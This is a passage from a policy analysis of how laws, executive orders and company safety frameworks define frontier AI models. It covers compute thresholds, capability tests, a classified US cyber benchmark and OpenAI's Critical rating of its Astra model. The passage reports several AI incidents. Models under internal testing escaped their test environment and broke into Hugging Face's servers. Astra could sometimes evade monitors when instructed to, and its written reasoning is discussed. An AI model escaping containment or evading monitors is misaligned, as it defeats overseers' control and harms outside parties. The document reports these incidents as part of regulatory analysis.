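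The 10²³ FLOP threshold applies to a much larger class, general-purpose models, whose providers have basic documentation and copyright duties. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds this amount and it can generate language, or images or video from text, with exceptions for models that turn out to be narrow. The Commission based the threshold on a passage in the AI Act's preamble about models with at least a billion parameters. It examined eight models of roughly that size and found that training them had taken between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

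Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* notes that the Commission's draft had used 10²² FLOP. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that several of the smaller models in its original sample, built by academic groups and research non-profits, did not represent the models the law should cover.

### How many models each threshold covers

| Threshold | April 2025 | May 2026 | End of 2028, median forecast (90% interval) |
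|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | About 30 | About 18 | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 3 | 81 (45–148) |

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives the 2025 counts and the forecasts, and CSIS gives the 2026 counts. Both use Epoch AI's data, yet the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP appears to fall by almost half in a year. A model's training compute does not decrease after training, so the two counts must have used different lists or criteria. CSIS refers to notable models currently on the market, so its count may leave out models that companies have withdrawn.

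Even more models meet the 10²³ FLOP threshold. When the European Commission's guidelines came out, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch had identified at least 201 models that used this much compute and another 126 that possibly did.

Kumar and Manning made their forecast in three steps. They first projected the compute available for AI, which they expect to grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year. They then allocated 40% of it to training models for release, falling to 30% from 2027, and the rest to research and running models. Finally, they divided the training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern in Epoch's data for 2017 to 2023. When testing the method on past years, they let the largest training run use from 5% to 50% of a year's training compute, because they could not know how large it would be.

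In that historical pattern, the total compute used to train models in each tenfold size band is about ten times that of the band below, so each band contains roughly the same number of models. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP covers little more than the top band when the largest model is just above 10²⁶ FLOP, but three bands when the largest reaches 10²⁸. The number of newly covered models therefore rises each year.

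The same pattern explains why a relative compute threshold would cover a steadier number of models. Kumar and Manning expect a threshold set at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far to cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. The drawback, as with other relative definitions, is that a developer would need to know how much compute its rivals had used in their largest training runs.

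The number of models that carry legal duties could be lower than these figures, because some models are available only in China and some came out before the EU's rules applied. It could also be higher, because companies that modify existing models may create additional ones. Kumar and Manning were unsure whether the EU would treat image and video generators as general-purpose. The Commission's guidelines, published three months later, say that these generators may qualify.

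The forecast relies on past spending patterns. If developers use a growing share of their compute to run models instead of training them, fewer models will cross each threshold than the paper predicts. The low count for May 2026 could reflect such a shift or a drop in how much companies disclose.

### Why a fixed number drifts

A fixed compute threshold covers more models as training runs grow. Heim and Koessler put the growth in training compute at about four times a year since 2010. At that rate, a developer goes from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP in about 20 months. This roughly matches the actual history: Epoch estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and all three models that CSIS found above 10²⁶ date from 2025. Once the leading developers have passed a threshold, cheaper chips allow smaller companies to cross it with models that would no longer be considered advanced.

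The threshold also becomes too narrow, because developers learn to get the same capability from less compute. Google's small Gemma 3 27B, released two years after GPT-4, scores higher on Epoch's index. GPT-4's training compute was above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, while Gemma's was less than a quarter of the threshold. One pair of models is weak evidence for a general rate, and developers may tune small models to do well on benchmarks. Still, it shows that a capability that needed more than 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 no longer did in 2025.

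Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger "parent" model, can have a similar effect. The Commission does not count the parent's training compute towards the smaller model's total. Suppose a parent took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and the developer uses 10²⁴ FLOP to generate private training data with it and 3 × 10²⁴ to train the smaller model. The smaller model's total is 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well under the EU's threshold, although much of its ability comes from a parent far above it. But counting the parent's compute would make every small model distilled from a parent above the threshold a systemic-risk model, however weak it was.

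Developers can also move computation from training to use. A reasoning model performs better the longer it works on a problem, and the training total excludes that computation. Following earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos, *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI at the stage of use, lists this as one of four ways to reach frontier capability below a compute threshold. The other three are fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding a trained model.

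GPT-4.5 is one of the three models that CSIS lists above 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-5, released later in 2025, is stronger, but Epoch AI's researchers concluded that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train it. They expected the dip to be temporary, since OpenAI could scale up training again. OpenAI has not published the training compute for either model, so outsiders cannot say with confidence whether GPT-5 exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP.

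The two kinds of drift need opposite corrections. Erben and colleagues explain that better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while society's growing ability to cope with AI and the limited staff of regulators are reasons to raise it. The right correction depends on the purpose of the rule. A government that wants early warning of new capabilities should raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow. One that wants to cover every model above a certain level of danger should lower it as training becomes more efficient, though it will soon have hundreds of models to deal with.

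Erben and colleagues want the EU to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models and recommend raising its threshold to 10²⁶. CSIS's count suggests that this threshold would now cover only three known models, which is too few. Kumar and Manning's forecast suggests that it would cover about 81 by the end of 2028, far too many, although a regulator could ignore the older ones. Any fixed threshold would cover 10 to 20 models only briefly.

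The EU's threshold was still 10²⁵ as of 27 July 2026 (European Commission, *Article 51*). By July 2025, France and Germany were pressing for a higher one to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months and that the Commission had still not committed to a change.

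### The case against compute, and the reply

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute thresholds were short-sighted and would probably fail to reduce risk. Smaller models had repeatedly outperformed larger ones because of better data and methods, and techniques applied after training could add substantial capability with little extra compute. She concluded that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changing too quickly to support a fixed threshold, and that governments had not justified the thresholds they had chosen.

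Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk, but argue that Hooker misjudges the threshold's purpose. In their view, it should serve as an initial filter to identify which models regulators should examine and to make companies spend money on understanding those models. Capability tests should then determine which safeguards each model needs. If a rule imposes precautions based on compute alone, the developer should be able to drop them once they prove unnecessary. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* likewise rejects compute as a direct basis for high-stakes decisions.

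Later evidence supports much of Hooker's criticism. Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and capability to weaken gradually, and thought thresholds were hard to evade because using less compute generally produces a worse model. The first reasoning models appeared within months of their paper. Since then, the top score on Epoch's index has risen more than twice as fast as the best score among non-reasoning models. At least part of that difference would not show up in a count of pre-training compute. By 2025 Heim had co-authored the Erben study, which acknowledges that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability has weakened.

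The same study also disagrees with the 2024 paper about which computation to count. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of. But they also cited estimates that such later improvements could be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computation that directly changes the deployed model's parameters. This is the better rule now that developers rely more on reinforcement learning, though it still leaves out the computation used for reasoning at run time.

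However, these findings are compatible with using a compute threshold as an initial filter. Such a filter can flag many harmless models and still be useful if the next stage can clear them with little effort. No one has proposed another measure that developers can calculate before training and outsiders can verify. Even *Beyond Training*, which covers what compute thresholds leave out, describes them as useful for initial screening.

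Missing a dangerous model is the more serious error for a filter, because later tests cannot correct it if nobody tests the model. This is a reason to set a low threshold or to add a second way for models to qualify. The EU's threshold is one-tenth of the American one, and the EU can also designate models below it, while the state laws have neither a low threshold nor a power to designate.

For models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, California's law uses compute as the filter Heim and Koessler intended. Compute determines which models are covered, and the law then requires large developers to explain how they decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities and what they do about it. Below 10²⁶, the definition doesn't take capability into account, so a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations is outside it even if the developer's own tests show that the model could help someone build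 a biological weapon.

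## Definitions by dangerous capability

A definition by dangerous capability covers any model that could help cause serious enough harm, however little computation its developer used. Such a definition fits the reason for regulating frontier AI more closely than a benchmark ranking or a compute total does, but it is harder to apply because someone has to find out what the model can do.

In July 2023, Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors from AI companies, universities and research institutes published *Frontier AI Regulation*, which defines frontier models as "highly capable foundation models" that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The paper gives four examples of such capabilities: enabling a non-expert to design and make a biological or chemical weapon, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, carrying out catastrophic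 cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

### Models that "could" be dangerous

"Frontier AI Regulation" deliberately defines frontier models as those that "could" have dangerous capabilities, rather than those that do. According to the paper, no model in use in 2023 was this dangerous, so a definition requiring proven danger would have covered nothing. Many of the precautions it proposes also apply before anyone knows what a model can do, such as predicting its abilities from smaller versions before the main training run. The paper advises regulators to assume that the next generation of leading models could qualify.

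However, "could" needs a standard of likelihood. The paper's appendix refers to models for which there is "good reason to believe" the danger exists, but gives no probability. A developer and a regulator could therefore disagree in good faith about whether an unfinished model qualifies.

The paper also acknowledged that this definition is hard to apply, because someone must assess how likely a model is to be dangerous before anyone can tell whether the rules cover it, but the rules are what would require that assessment. A company therefore cannot use such a definition to decide beforehand which of its models to test. Some of the paper's authors preferred to define frontier development as work that aims at new and broad capabilities, which would not require assessing danger first.

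Even a thorough test does not permanently settle a model's status. Skills can appear suddenly as models grow, and a foundation model has too many possible uses to test them all. Users also find new ways to improve a model's results after its release. Early users of language models, for example, got much better answers by asking the model to reason step by step. The paper recommends repeating a lighter version of the risk assessment regularly, such as every three months. It also suggests that a model could be officially designated as posing no severe risk if it shows no clear evidence of such risk after perhaps 12 months of monitoring.

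Testing can also come too late. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The non-profit Protect Democracy recounts the incident in its *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over federal AI rules. A rule that applied only after tests had shown a dangerous cyber capability would not have required any precautions during those tests.

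The appendix to *Frontier AI Regulation* considers several ways to identify the models in advance. One is a compute threshold such as 10²⁶ FLOP, probably more than any training run had used by then. A formula could lower the threshold as developers learned to get more from the same compute, much as American laws adjust dollar amounts for inflation.

Another option is to exempt any new model that regulators expect to perform worse than one that has already passed safety tests. The class of frontier models would then shrink as regulators learned more. But a new model might look weaker than the tested one and still be more dangerous, because its developer had used a better algorithm or dataset. Regulators would have to judge which differences mattered, often from commercially sensitive information.

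The paper does not settle on any of these options. It calls for clear exemptions for models with no reasonable chance of being dangerous, so that small companies and academics can be sure the rules do not apply to them.

### How state laws divide the work

California's S.B. 53 avoids this circularity because it selects models by compute alone. It separately defines the "catastrophic risk" that large developers must look for in those models. New York's RAISE Act also defines the covered models and the risk separately.

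S.B. 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also happen in one of the ways the law lists, which differ from the dangers in the 2023 paper and in Executive Order 14409.

| Danger | *Frontier AI Regulation* | California's "catastrophic risk" | Executive Order 14409 |
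|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon | Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Not covered |
| Cyberattacks | Capabilities that could cause catastrophic harm | Attacks by a model without meaningful human oversight | "Advanced cyber capabilities", by a classified test |
| Loss of control | Evading human control | Evading the control of the developer or user | Not covered |
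| Other crimes | Not listed | Acts without meaningful human oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them | Not covered |
| Disinformation | Highly persuasive and tailored to individuals | Not covered | Not covered |

The cyberattack provision in California's definition requires the model to act without meaningful human oversight. It would not cover an attack on a power grid in which a criminal gang directed the model step by step, however much damage the attack caused.

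The definition describes a harm, and nobody can test directly whether a model will contribute to 50 deaths. Developers have to choose indirect tests, such as whether the model can guide a novice through a laboratory procedure, and decide what result is worrying. Two companies could therefore reach different conclusions about equally capable models. Both models would still be frontier models under the law, whatever the companies concluded.

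### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 uses a capability test to select the models it covers. According to the Federal Register text, the Treasury Secretary, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to produce a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for developers.

The benchmarking process assesses the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order contains no compute figure, comparison with other models or requirement that a model be general-purpose. As worded, it could cover a narrow model that only finds flaws in software, but it would not cover a general-purpose model that could help someone make a pathogen unless that model also met the cyber threshold.

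The order is ambiguous about who decides whether a particular model is covered. After describing the threshold, it assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. That phrase could refer just to setting the threshold, not to deciding whether each model meets it. A later clause lets developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a model qualifies, without naming an official. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, reads the order as giving the NSA director the final word on each model. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) goes further and concludes that the director both sets the standard and applies it. On any of these readings, a developer that disagrees has no appeal under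 the order, which expressly creates no rights enforceable against the government.

Under the voluntary framework, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. Public release comes after that, and the order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model before then, so it is inaccurate to describe the government's access, as people often do, as 30 days before public release. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, adds that nobody has defined when the 30 days start, what would justify an extension, or what happens when they end.

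The order also directs the government to help federal agencies, local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities gain access to covered models, where appropriate, to strengthen their cyber defences. The label therefore marks a model as useful to defenders as well as dangerous if misused, so some developers may want it.

The order's section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release, so a developer can decline to take part, and the order contains no penalty for declining.

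### The framework since August 2026

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later, an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was finished, but the official would not describe its contents. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework itself is unclassified, but the White House declined to publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

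Semafor, citing Politico, reports that the vetting would cover only top-tier models from American developers and exempt lower-cost software. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the framework as applying to certain models whose code is not public. In late August, however, a senior NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The official did not name the participating companies.

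If the reported limits are correct, the class is narrower in practice than the order's wording suggests. A Chinese open-weight model could exceed the cyber threshold without ever undergoing review. Excluding such models has a practical reason, since a voluntary early-access arrangement can do little about a foreign developer that does not take part, or about weights that anyone can already download. But a model's status would then depend partly on its country of origin and its rank among other models, as well as on its capabilities.

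Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four government bodies on 1 September. It asked for the text, participants' names, the terms of participation and the legal basis, but not the classified benchmarks or thresholds. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

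On 30 October, the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a post on a small news blog, describes the government's list of the records. One is a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government withheld it under three exemptions, including one for classified information, although officials had said in August that the framework was unclassified. A judge would have to decide whether some of the document is classified after all or the government is claiming an exemption that does not apply.

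Outsiders have also lost a source of public test results. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the Commerce Department's small AI testing centre had stopped publishing its research and its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Later federal actions did not fill the gap. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical threats and hire outside auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported on 3 December that the companies had since agreed to choose an auditor by the end of the year and to aim for a first board-level compliance review by 31 January 2027. The accord binds the companies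 that signed it, so it works without the NSA's threshold.

A separate order signed the same day directed agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and called for a proposed statutory definition of the new term by late November. According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name* (2026), agencies do not have to change earlier presidential actions, so the term "covered frontier model" and its undisclosed threshold remain in place.

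### Restricting models by name

The government's strictest action against AI models in 2026 did not use a definition of frontier AI. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau sent Anthropic a directive concerning two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Protect Democracy, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, and public access to both models stopped worldwide. The bureau had never used this authority to control access to an AI model. At first, Anthropic could restore Mythos 5 only to trusted partners that government agencies designated. On 30 June, the bureau lifted the controls on both models.

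The order's clause against licensing did not prevent this, because the clause limits only what the government can do under that section of the order, and the directive relied on export-control law.

Naming the models suited a government that wanted to act quickly. Nobody had to agree on a threshold, and Anthropic could not argue that its models fell just below one. The directive also did not affect other models with the same capabilities, which a general rule would have covered. But it gave other developers no standard to apply to their own products, so a company about to release a strong model in late June could not tell whether it would receive a directive too.

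OpenAI's customers faced similar uncertainty that month. Protect Democracy alleges that the company privately agreed with the government to limit its newest models to vetted partners, and De Mooy describes a two-week restricted rollout of GPT-5.6. By August, about 100 organisations had approved access to restricted models, although the government had published no criteria for choosing the organisations. De Mooy points out that every hospital, bank or university building on a frontier model now depends on a product the government can switch off without warning.

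### Arguments for and against a secret test

A secret benchmark is harder to cheat. Developers usually tune models to score higher on public tests, but a developer that wanted to avoid review could train its model to fail the published questions while keeping the underlying ability. According to Hickok, a published benchmark could also show adversaries which attacks the government can and cannot detect.

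She objects that the order keeps far more than the questions secret. Participating companies will presumably learn how their own models scored, but developers without security clearance may not, even when they built the model. Smaller companies, researchers and journalists cannot find out where the threshold is or whether the NSA applies it consistently. Regulators of medicines and cars, by contrast, publish at least some of their criteria, and outsiders can later examine their decisions.

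Secrecy may also favour the largest companies. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the White House to publish the framework, and that the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A company that submits several models can also use the answers to work out roughly where the threshold lies, while a newcomer with its first strong model has no earlier answers to use.

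Semafor's columnist is less troubled. He thinks the science of testing is too immature for the government to have much worth hiding, and that the arrangement is mainly meant to give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. But if he is right about the science, publishing the procedure would reveal little, and a "covered" label would be weak evidence that a model is dangerous.

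The Federation of American Scientists proposes that independent assessors check a secret test without publishing it. The assessors would be federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already hold the necessary clearances and do not depend on AI companies for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. This could catch errors in the test but would cause some delay, and a developer still could not tell in advance whether its model was likely to be covered.

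De Mooy's proposal addresses that problem by having the government publish a screening line and keep the detailed tests classified. For decades, American export controls have likewise used public thresholds, such as encryption key length or processor performance, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. For AI, the public line could be an amount of compute or a description of the cyber capabilities that trigger a review. A developer could then predict, before training finished, whether the government would want to examine its model.

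Such a line would reveal little. A compute threshold doesn't show what the NSA can detect, and adversaries would not be surprised to learn that the agency wants to examine models that can find and exploit software flaws on their own. The proposal also gives a workable meaning to "could" in the 2023 definition. Models above the public line would count as models that could be dangerous, and the classified tests would determine which of them are.

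A compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have caught only the three known models that CSIS counted in May 2026, and it might have missed a smaller model with strong hacking skills. A threshold of 10²⁵ would have added about fifteen more, which is manageable if the NSA can clear harmless models quickly. A public description of capabilities would identify the right models more accurately, but it would rely on developers to run their own tests honestly. De Mooy recognises that compute alone is not enough, and would combine any public threshold with capability tests, checks for significant changes after training, and a power to update the criteria. Commercially available machines soon overtook the old supercomputer thresholds, which is a good reason to include that power from the start.

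## Which models company safety frameworks cover

Leading AI companies already combine a broad first screen with tests for dangerous capabilities, much as De Mooy proposes for the government, but they set both the screen and the tests themselves. They publish these rules in safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities a company looks for and the safeguards it adds when it finds them. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. Other companies promised frameworks in the Seoul commitments. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers that have published one.

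### The first screen

Companies update their models too often to run slow expert studies on every version, so they need a quicker way to choose which versions to study. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold, unless existing safeguards address the risk. That includes every frontier model OpenAI plans to release. The framework gives o1 and o3 as examples of frontier models but does not define the term.

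Most of the other examples are defined relative to earlier models. OpenAI also assesses agents that substantially advance the capability frontier, including important agents that only its own staff use, as well as small updates and distilled models that prove unexpectedly strong. A model distilled or fine-tuned from one below OpenAI's "High" threshold ordinarily needs no further safety measures unless there is reason to think it is significantly more capable than the original.

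OpenAI's framework covers deployments, so an unchanged model can need a new assessment, for example if OpenAI releases the model's weights or lets customers fine-tune it. In unclear cases, a panel of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework applies.

OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model, with warning scores set in advance. The panel can then ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies or expert attempts to misuse the model. OpenAI treats a single test result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

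Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) also starts with a quick check, which uses "leading indicators" to rule out some threat scenarios early. Google DeepMind runs early-warning tests, and in April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" to its *Frontier Safety Framework*. A model that reaches one of these receives some assessment and safeguards before it reaches a "critical capability level", as the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains.

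OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, addresses the company's legal duties and covers frontier models as California defines them and systemic-risk models under the EU AI Act. Its scope therefore depends partly on compute, unlike that of the Preparedness Framework. A small model with unexpectedly strong hacking skills could fall under the Preparedness Framework without meeting either legal definition.

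### Capability thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes how companies typically use two thresholds in sequence. The first identifies abilities that could enable extreme harm without safeguards. The second determines whether training or deployment is acceptable. A model with a dangerous capability can therefore still be acceptable to release if its safeguards are good enough.

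OpenAI's framework defines two levels of dangerous capability. A "High" model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, while a "Critical" model opens a new route to such harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Meaningfully helps a novice create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production process without human help |
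| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful vulnerabilities automatically | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a high-level goal |
| AI self-improvement | Equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer, compared with 2024 | Outperforms human research scientists, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, for several months |

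These thresholds are absolute, even those that involve a comparison, because the comparison date is fixed. The biology threshold is based on how much a model adds to the tools available in 2021, so a rival's later model cannot raise it.

Other companies' biology thresholds may be less stable. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found that most of them depend, with slight variations, on whether a model gives people without much scientific training significant help in getting, making or using biological weapons, beyond what "other available resources" already offer. If those resources include other companies' models, the threshold moves as those models improve. Once one company has released a model that gives novices significant help, an equally capable model from a second company adds little to what is already available. The second model could therefore fall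 below the threshold, even though it would be well above a 2021 baseline. A drafter who wants an absolute threshold can avoid this by comparing models with the resources available on a fixed date.

The remaining companies describe their thresholds in different ways. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced its Frontier AI Framework in April 2026, bases its thresholds on how much a model would contribute to specific catastrophic scenarios. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* sets "Critical Capability Thresholds" and rules out deploying a model above them without appropriate safeguards. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) uses quantitative thresholds for malicious use and loss of control. As of July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is built around Risk Reports and a public safety roadmap. Its AI Safety Levels, the sets of safeguards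 central to the 2025 version, appear in an appendix.

| Framework | Models it covers | How the company assesses them | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, 2025 | New or changed deployments, including every frontier release | Automated tests, then expert studies if needed | High and Critical, in three areas |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | Models that meet California's or the EU's legal definition | Automated tests before release, plus other evidence | Three tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control |
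| Anthropic, July 2026 | Its own models that may pose catastrophic risks | Risk Reports, with provision for external review | AI Safety Levels, discussed in an appendix |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Frontier models with high-impact capabilities | Early-warning tests and tracked capability levels | Critical capability levels |
| Meta, April 2026 | "Frontier AI" | Analysis of catastrophic scenarios | Substantial contribution to a scenario |
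| Microsoft, February 2026 | Models that may have high-risk capabilities | Leading indicators, then deeper study | Tracked capabilities that threaten national security or public safety at scale |
| Amazon, 2025 | Advanced, highly capable frontier models | Safety evaluations before deployment | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research |
| xAI, December 2025 | xAI's models, such as Grok | Quantitative measurements | Malicious use and loss of control |

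A later version of xAI's framework, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (30 June 2026), follows the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. It also provides for adding new areas of risk if they become significant and severe enough.

### From "High" to "Critical" at OpenAI

In December 2025, OpenAI said it was planning as though new models could pose a "High" cyber risk (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*). Two months later it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's policy allows it to apply such a label when it cannot rule out a capability, even without direct evidence that the model has it.

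Later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, also received the High label. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in an unreleased model, Astra. The company immediately paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical label on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those vulnerabilities in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and in the process found and used two previously unknown flaws.

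Experts also tested Astra against a well-defended browser and operating system. It built an attack that escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. These results correspond much more directly to the written threshold than a benchmark score does.

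The table compares what the framework requires for a High model with what OpenAI did for Astra.

| | High | Critical: GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Reports on the model's capabilities and on safeguards against misuse and unauthorised actions | Isolated test environments, expert-led attacks, and an alignment test that the model must pass before internal use |
| Access inside OpenAI | Stronger security, with further safeguards before large-scale use | Stricter isolation, encrypted copies of the model, and monitoring whenever it uses tools |
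| Release | Allowed once safeguards against misuse are strong enough | Broad release, but with advanced cyber functions limited at first to a small group of testers |

Some of the delay was due to the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra. After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the wider slowdown to both the incident and the early evidence about Astra. The suspected Critical capability clearly led OpenAI to extend its monitoring on 7 August. OpenAI already required monitoring during training and testing with tools for models as capable as Sol, and it now required monitoring for every use of Astra with tools. Monitoring typically adds about 20% to the computation it covers.

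OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. In tests where users tried to get around restrictions on cyber requests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to try.

For Critical models, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. It also sets the expectation that OpenAI will update the framework before any model reaches that level. OpenAI was less strict with Astra, stopping only the work that fell short of its new controls and continuing the rest. It then used a single announcement to classify Astra as Critical, describe the safeguards and declare them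 sufficient. The company could argue that it had specified what was needed by then, but it had not published a standard beforehand that outsiders could use to check the decision.

OpenAI had said on 18 August that it would revise the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before public release. It also said that OpenAI was holding back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, until the model met the company's safety standards. A model that narrowly misses "Critical" still has to pass the reviews at each stage, so the exact label matters less.

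### When a rival's model changes the rules

Required safeguards can change even when a capability threshold is absolute. OpenAI's framework allows the company to reduce its required safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI reasons that such a release could greatly increase the danger to everyone and limit how much its own safeguards can achieve. For example, refusing to help a criminal prevents less harm if the criminal can get the same help elsewhere.

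Before adjusting its safeguards, the company must rigorously confirm what its rival has done. The adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and the company must acknowledge it publicly. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's, and it must share information to support that claim.

These conditions prevent OpenAI from simply copying the least careful company, but they still allow standards to fall in steps. If a rival weakens its safeguards, OpenAI can weaken its own while remaining slightly stricter, and it can do so again if another rival goes lower. Each step might add little risk by itself, which is the problem *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* identifies in judging models by their marginal risk. The main protection against this is the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself assesses whether that condition is met.

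Rivals can also influence OpenAI's ordinary decisions. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds. That part of the framework doesn't separately require OpenAI to announce how much a rival's release affected the decision, so an observer who looked only for public use of the special clause could miss the effect.

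Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 of the policy, released in February 2026, has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause development for lack of adequate safeguards if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

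The argument for this condition is that a company that pauses alone may let a less careful one take the lead. It would then lose influence over the technology without making anyone safer. A company with a large lead can wait because its rivals cannot quickly overtake it.

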